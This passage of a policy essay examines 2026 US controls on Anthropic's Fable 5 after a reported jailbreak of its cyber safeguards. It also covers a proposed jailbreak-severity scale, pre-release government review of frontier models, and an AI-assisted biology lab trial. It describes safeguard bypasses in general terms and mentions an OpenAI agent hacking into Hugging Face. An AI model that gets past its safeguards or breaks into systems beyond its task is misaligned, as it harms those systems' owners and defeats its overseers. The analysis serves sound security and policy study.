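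A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein concluded that the Commerce Department would have to justify such a broad ban by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, the point the two sides disputed.

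A ban based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use one just as easily. It makes more sense if officials were worried about spies too. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported growing concern in Washington that insiders might steal model weights. But the ban could have stopped some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards from working on the model.

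### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, gave the government's side the day after the order. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown how to get past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that Sacks wanted the restriction lifted as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. Sacks described what the jailbreak made possible as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

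Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, in which the model had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and CEPA, another think tank, reports that Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to comply. The two accounts of the negotiations could both be true, since Amodei may well have refused to withdraw the model, as Sacks said, after receiving a short deadline and few details, as Anthropic said.

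Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. So even if an attacker had discovered the Amazon technique on the first day, those results would have given them nothing they could not get from older models. The new classifier presumably does little to hinder such an attacker, because it sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws unless its own safeguards stop it.

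This result suited Anthropic, but it has some outside support. Before the order, Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who helped set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme, to review Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it, and that turning the model's output into test scripts had taken several manual steps. She saw the results as ordinary defensive work, since defenders also have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so there was little independent checking of either side's account.

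The real danger would have been if the technique also made Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can. The comparison can't show whether it would if the test code contained only flaws that weaker models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it did not unlock the model's skill at combining several flaws into a complete attack. Outsiders would need to try the technique on much harder code to check this.

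The government had reason to take any bypass seriously. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to defeat, Fable 5 would be dangerous too. That was a good reason to investigate urgently, and perhaps to pause access briefly while experts tested harder cases. But it was a much weaker reason for the order the government gave, because the known results did not show that anyone had reached the dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

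### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores. The last column of the table applies them to the Amazon finding.

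| Measure | Question | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Several flaws, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Medium: the technique was simple, but the test scripts took manual work |
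| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Low or medium at first, high once news reports had described it |

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the other measures are not scored. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding is a CJS-0. But if an assessor thought the technique gave attackers even a small advantage, the other three scores would count, and publicity had already raised one of them. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether the technique gives attackers an advantage, which Anthropic and the government disputed. With a shared scale, they would at least have known to test for that advantage.

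The total also sets only a minimum level, which assessors can raise for several reasons, including a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon. Moussouris had written that the behaviour Amazon found "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, which could have been grounds for a higher level. Anthropic then blocked the technique within about two weeks, but the block interrupted ordinary coding more often, which suggests she was right that a fix would make the model worse.

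A jailbreak's capability gain changes over time because it is measured against the tools that exist at that moment. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. This would have been a major gain for an attacker in December 2021, before the flaw was disclosed, but would score zero today because every scanner can find it. This approach is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It is less reassuring as a rule for a whole industry, because every developer could point to its competitors' models and give its own jailbreaks a low score, even while the total danger was growing.

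CNAS proposed a similar test but added "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also for a long task that the model carries out alone. Depth matters because an intrusion has many phases. CNAS also wanted government agencies to reproduce and assess each jailbreak. Resilient Cyber worried about developers owning a scale that grades their own products. It also drew a lesson from the scores long used for software flaws, which measure how bad a flaw could be. One study found that choosing flaws to fix by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Evidence of actual attacks is a better guide, but the draft jailbreak scale doesn't measure whether attackers are using the technique.

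### Was there any hostile use?

There is no public evidence that a hostile actor used Fable 5 to attack anyone before its withdrawal. But the model was available for only three days, and in earlier cases the first known misuse of an AI tool came weeks or months after release. Anthropic's review of usage, which found no successful bypass, covered at most those three days.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) is better evidence because it covers a longer period. It describes malicious activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one case involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* identifies the exception as distillation. Fable 5 had been public for about 65 days by the end of August, so attackers had much more time to misuse it than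 in June. Anthropic may have missed some cases, but the classifiers and stored records should make misuse of Fable 5 easier to notice than misuse of its other models, so the absence of cases is some evidence against widespread misuse.

The attackers in the September report used models that were less capable but easier to misuse. This suggests that Fable 5's safeguards may have diverted attackers more than they stopped them. Diverting attackers is still useful if the weaker models make attacks slower or less likely to succeed.

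The distillation case is a different kind of threat because someone who copies a model's abilities into another model can release the copy without safeguards. The harm may come months later from a model with a different name, so a count of attacks made with Fable 5 would not include it.

Universal jailbreaks are more serious, but Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return on 30 June, and the September report includes no attack that resulted from one. It would be unwise to count on this lasting, because Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and AISI took only six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 in April.

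Amazon's result shows that capable researchers can find a narrow bypass within days of a public release. Perhaps they can do it sooner, since Kahn reported that it was unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic. A state or a well-funded criminal group could presumably do the same, so there may be many attempts from the first day. But the case does not show that such a bypass makes attacks more likely to succeed, because this one produced nothing that attackers didn't already have.

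### What defenders lost

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories objected to taking the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly. They also worried that developers would remove useful abilities from future models to avoid similar orders.

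The letter also argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders were already using other models for similar work. If so, losing Fable 5 for 19 days can't have hurt defenders much, which weakens the letter's first argument. Fable 5 also blocked so much security work that people in the field were joking about it on launch day, as the letter noted.

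The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious, because Glasswing partners used it without the cyber safeguards and it could do things that Fable 5 would not. Amazon's complaint concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave no obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from organisations that were supposed to have its full abilities. American partners waited at least two weeks to get it back, and foreign partners waited longer. Some allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, according to Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Just Security.

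Even this loss may have been smaller than it sounds, because partners who still had Mythos Preview, which was only slightly weaker than Mythos 5, could have continued most of their work. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, presumably including Preview. The lasting damage was probably to planning, since a hospital supplier or a foreign government now had to allow for losing its main security tool on a Friday evening without notice.

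Attackers lost less because they could keep using the other models that had matched Amazon's results, and the order did not affect open-weight models they had already downloaded. Moussouris wrote in July that the withdrawal had also inconvenienced Chinese developers who were distilling American models, but had not slowed them down.

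## Access for governments before release: the US order of June 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, had no access, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was reportedly testing it. The NSA had access even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) pointed out that members of a private online forum had also got into the model, without permission, before CISA had access.

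Banks and power companies often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, so its lack of access affected many other organisations. It is unclear why CISA lacked access. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, but CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA got the model around 10 June, two months after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

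### What the order says

By then President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order creates a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director and several White House officials. The order contains no public definition of the term.

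The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A model could therefore go to the government a month before chosen companies get it, and several more weeks could pass before its public release.

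An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Industry sources told CNN that many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly (*Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, CNN story in Style Magazine).

Two other parts of the order are meant to help defenders. The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify those found and decide which patches are most urgent. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing mostly left out organisations of this kind. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced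 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This does not stop officials from using other laws. Ten days later the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of that statement alone.

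### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first big test of the new approach, although the framework did not exist yet. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile actors could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

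On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies and had been seeing previews of the model for a month. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

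OpenAI had rated the model below "critical", the top level of cyber risk in its rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. But it roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, so officials had some reason for caution.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The limited period had lasted 12 days. The government has not published what it learned in that time, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

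It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A White House official also denied that the government approves releases, in a CNBC story reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI could legally have refused its request, which came less than two weeks after those controls began, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did.

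When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic committed to more pre-release testing, information sharing and joint research with the US government. It also said it would expand early access so that government partners could evaluate its models independently, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which says this collaboration "probably looks like regulation to most of us".

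### The secret framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but does not plan to publish it. The order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies take part in each review. They must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. Officials encouraged companies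 to submit models that are as close to final as possible.

Companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have been working largely from memory. In *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. This had become urgent after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

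OpenAI followed the voluntary process for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review "productive" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

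| Model | Government access | First companies | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | NSA and CAISI by April; CISA around 10 June | About 50 partners from 7 April | None, but Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Previews for about a month before launch | Around 20 companies from 26 June | Approved on 8 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release, length unknown | Daybreak partners from 3 September | Planned within days |

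The dates for Astra come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers after the wider release, so the last column does not mean that everyone got the full model.

Some officials want the arrangement to go further. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). In October two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, asked the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). Two days later, CISA and the NSA led the release of voluntary guidance that recommended independent testing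 and stronger barriers to stop models escaping from test environments (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### Open-weight models

The framework's largest gap is that it leaves out open-weight models. It explicitly does not restrict them once they are public. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so a review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

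The framework leaves out open-weight models partly because many of the best are Chinese, and a voluntary American process has no influence over their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the process "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But this does not explain why the framework also leaves out American open-weight models, whose developers could take part as easily as OpenAI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which the administration presumably wants to avoid.

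Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the August briefing they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Until they do, a hostile actor who can't get a covered model can wait for an open-weight one of similar ability. That wait was about seven months for Mythos Preview.

### Gold Eagle

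The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after its deadline. The White House (2026) promised that it would receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". But it coordinates the work and can't order a company to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data.

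In August CISA opened a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps check whether reported flaws are real, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This could save a lot of work if several organisations use similar models to search the same program for flaws.

Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. This seems right. With a good ranking, open-source maintainers would know where to start on their backlog of reports, but someone would still have to write and review the patches.

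### Why share a model with the government early?

Government agencies run many old and important systems, and can start protecting them sooner if they know what a new model can do. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". Altman expects close work with government safety institutes, in America and elsewhere, to become more important as models improve.

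Sharing what a model has discovered can help even if the agencies never use the model. In a headline on 2 December, The Record reported federal officials as saying that AI firms had disclosed "recent discoveries" on cryptography, and that the NSA wanted a quicker switch to encryption that can resist quantum computers (listed in *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*). If the discoveries prompted the NSA's advice, this is a good example of early sharing, because replacing encryption takes years and no developer could organise it alone.

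Government testing is also a check on the developer. When Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how dangerous the Fable 5 bypass was, almost nobody else had seen the evidence. If CAISI had tested the safeguards thoroughly and both sides had agreed on how to rate a bypass, they might have settled the question before release.

The NSA also knows more about foreign hackers' private tools than Anthropic or OpenAI does, which matters because whether a model makes an attacker more capable depends on what that attacker can already do. This is a good reason to involve the NSA, but it doesn't show that the NSA should also decide which models are covered.

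Some critics of the process accept the basic idea. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls pre-release security review "reasonable in principle", since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

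### Leaks and the government's own hacking

Each agency with early access is another place a model could leak from. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers. The NSA lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue, and this autumn hackers got into unclassified systems used by the CIA and the FBI. The framework's access limits and logs are sensible protections, and the classified networks that hold the most sensitive material are harder to break into.

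The harm from a leak would depend on what the government receives. The developer can close a stolen account if officials use the model through its servers, but a thief who took a copy of the weights from an agency could remove the safeguards and use the model indefinitely. It is unclear from the public reports which kind of access the framework requires.

The NSA also breaks into foreign computers. It could use a month of early access to find software flaws for its own operations without telling the software's makers. The order does not require agencies to disclose flaws they find while testing a model. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process may cover those flaws, but it lets the government keep some of them secret. The order calls for restrictions on how agencies use the models, which might rule out searching for flaws to exploit, but those restrictions are in the secret framework.

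Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the memorandum also bars vendors from disabling or changing AI systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves. So the government wants to use the same models it reviews. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight in a civilian-led framework, told Fortune (2026) that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

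Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a smaller change in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold and also decides which models meet it. Liu thinks nobody with enough expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. She would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities, though their assessments would take up part of an already short review. Because they work for the Defense Department, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting government pressure.

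### Favouritism and the firms left out

Conner's main worry is political favoritism. Without published rules, he argued, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help a competitor. Both examples are hypothetical, but the concern has some basis, because Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court when the government restricted its models. Conner accepted that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with disclosure and court review.

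Secrecy may also favour large companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework and attended the briefing, while companies that weren't invited still don't know what it contains. Semafor reported that the uninvited companies may not volunteer for a process they know so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the text published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

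The White House replied that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three biggest. A small developer may also benefit from being left out, because it avoids the work and possible delay of a review. The disadvantage will become serious if customers start to treat a government review as a sign that a model is safe, or if smaller security companies can't get onto the list of trusted partners.

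De Mooy offers the most practical answer to the secrecy. For decades, the government published the thresholds in its export rules for encryption and computer chips but kept its assessment methods classified. She argues that it could do the same here by publishing the abilities that trigger a review, the criteria for trusted partners and the reasons for each decision, none of which would tell an attacker how to break into a system.

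Allied governments complain that it is unclear whether any of them can become trusted partners, even though they use much of the same software as the United States. If they can't, the NSA may learn of a danger to British or German hospitals weeks before those countries' agencies do.

### Britain and the Paris Call

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can test models early without keeping everything secret. It published its evaluation of Mythos Preview and tried to jailbreak Fable 5 before its release. It also tests open-weight models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the United States, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

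AISI still depends on developers for access before release, and its access to Fable 5 was brief. It is a research body and can't stop a launch. Developers may cooperate partly for that reason, but if a company ignores its findings, AISI's main way to influence it is publicity.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is meant to spread some of these practices. France, Canada and four other countries signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to warn each other about serious incidents, but that the text contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call could help allied governments learn of dangers sooner, but it gives them no right to see a model before its release.

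### Is 30 days long enough?

Thirty days of access is probably useful for finding problems with a model's safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and Anthropic took about two weeks to block the technique that Amazon had found in Fable 5. A month is long enough to find and fix one or two such problems, but not to retrain a model whose abilities turn out to be too dangerous. The request for nearly finished models means that the tests apply to what the public will use, but the developer has less time to change it.

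Fixing the software flaws that a model finds takes longer. If a patch takes two weeks to write and a program updates itself within another week, the fix takes 21 days, which leaves testers nine days to find and check a flaw. For software that customers take three months to update, even the 90 days in the earlier draft would have been too short. Experience with Mythos Preview suggests that two weeks for a patch is optimistic, because open-source maintainers fixed few of the serious flaws reported to them in the first six weeks.

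The software's makers may not have the model during those 30 days, since the order gives the government access before the trusted partners. Agencies would then have to find the flaws themselves and report them to the makers, perhaps through Gold Eagle. CISA is poorly placed to do much of this because of its staff cuts.

Patches released during the review also put anyone who is slow to install them at risk. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Once attackers have a model that good, they can study a month's worth of patches very quickly.

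Defenders get more than 30 days in total, because the time with trusted partners comes afterwards and safeguards should slow attackers even after the public release. But the partner stage lasted only 12 days for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned one of a few days for Astra, compared with the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. De Mooy notes that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She wants a firm limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop it. That would protect developers from an endless review, but a hospital that takes three months to install a patch would still be unprotected on the day of release.

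## Biological weapons: when motive and money were not enough

Anyone with a copy of a working software exploit can run it, and attackers sometimes use a newly published flaw within a day. Making a biological weapon requires growing and handling living organisms, which takes practice as well as information. A well-funded group with a strong wish to kill can therefore fail for years, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did in the 1990s. A recent trial tested whether AI models help beginners learn this kind of laboratory work.

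### Aum Shinrikyo

Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum's chemical attacks because those had killed people. Its biological programme stayed obscure until a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the difficulties these leaders recalled. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, considers what the case implies for other groups. The leaders were describing events from well over a decade before, so the details are less certain than the outcome.

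Aum had targets and was well resourced by any ordinary standard. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

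Aum also had a motive. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and came to believe that the cult should hasten it. In 1990, after the cult had spent millions on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes, he ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison. They attacked within months, spraying liquid from trucks near the parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

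That autumn the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. Aum thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in 1993 it released tonnes of material in Tokyo. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did, not even the several members who accidentally breathed it in.

Aum made its first attempts almost at once and kept trying for three years, but its chance of success seems to have stayed close to zero. In the formula E[H] = N × P × h, N was well above zero from the first year, and the low P kept the expected harm down.

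### Why the biological programme failed

Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous organism to work with. It avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that the police could trace a purchase. But Bleek thinks the programme would probably have failed even with one, because Aum's methods were too crude at every later stage.

Money could not easily buy the missing skill. The programme's head had advanced training, but not in working with bacteria. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Secrecy made the problem worse, because the cult could not openly ask which of its thousands of educated members knew how to do the job. Only about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks and killings themselves, and others who helped often did not know what they were working on.

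Aum was also badly run. Its leaders lost interest quickly and gave little thought to technical problems. They looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines, and several members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for ideas. Bleek blames this mismanagement for Aum's failure about as much as the difficulty of biology, so we can't infer from this case how long a patient and competent group would need.

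The chemical programme did better. On 20 March 1995 Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum had also killed and injured people with sarin before then, but most of its attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents failed.

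Danzig explained the difference by saying that a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). But chemical weapons also took Aum time to develop. It was already building a plant for them in the autumn of 1990, more than four years before the subway attack, although its fear of a raid interrupted the work.

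### A trial with 153 novices

An AI model can supply recipes and answer questions at any hour, but users must still practise the techniques themselves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of help improves novices' performance in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

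For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks were a proxy for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main test was whether a participant completed all three of the cell, DNA assembly and virus production tasks.

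| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but so few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

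Several secondary results do suggest a benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and they succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates with the cells just missed statistical significance for the whole group (P = 0.059) but reached it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

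Experts and experienced forecasters had expected much more, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what good technique looks like. The models were useful for step-by-step instructions but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a beginner could not easily spot the mistake. Over the eight weeks, people using AI lost some faith in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

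The participants' task was easier than a terrorist group's would be. Such a group would have to find its own premises and materials without attracting attention, and then combine the separate steps into one project. But the participants had only 156 hours each, about a month of full-time work, and nothing like Aum's motive. If AI mostly helps people get further before they fail, a group that keeps trying for years could gain more from it than the participants did.

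### What newer models have changed

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because later tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. More recent evidence comes mainly from developers' own tests, which tend to measure planning and analysis rather than hands-on laboratory work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one such test from Anthropic's documentation. Teams had 16 hours to write a report on one of two research problems with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. For reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, the estimate was 8.4 days. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos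 5.2.

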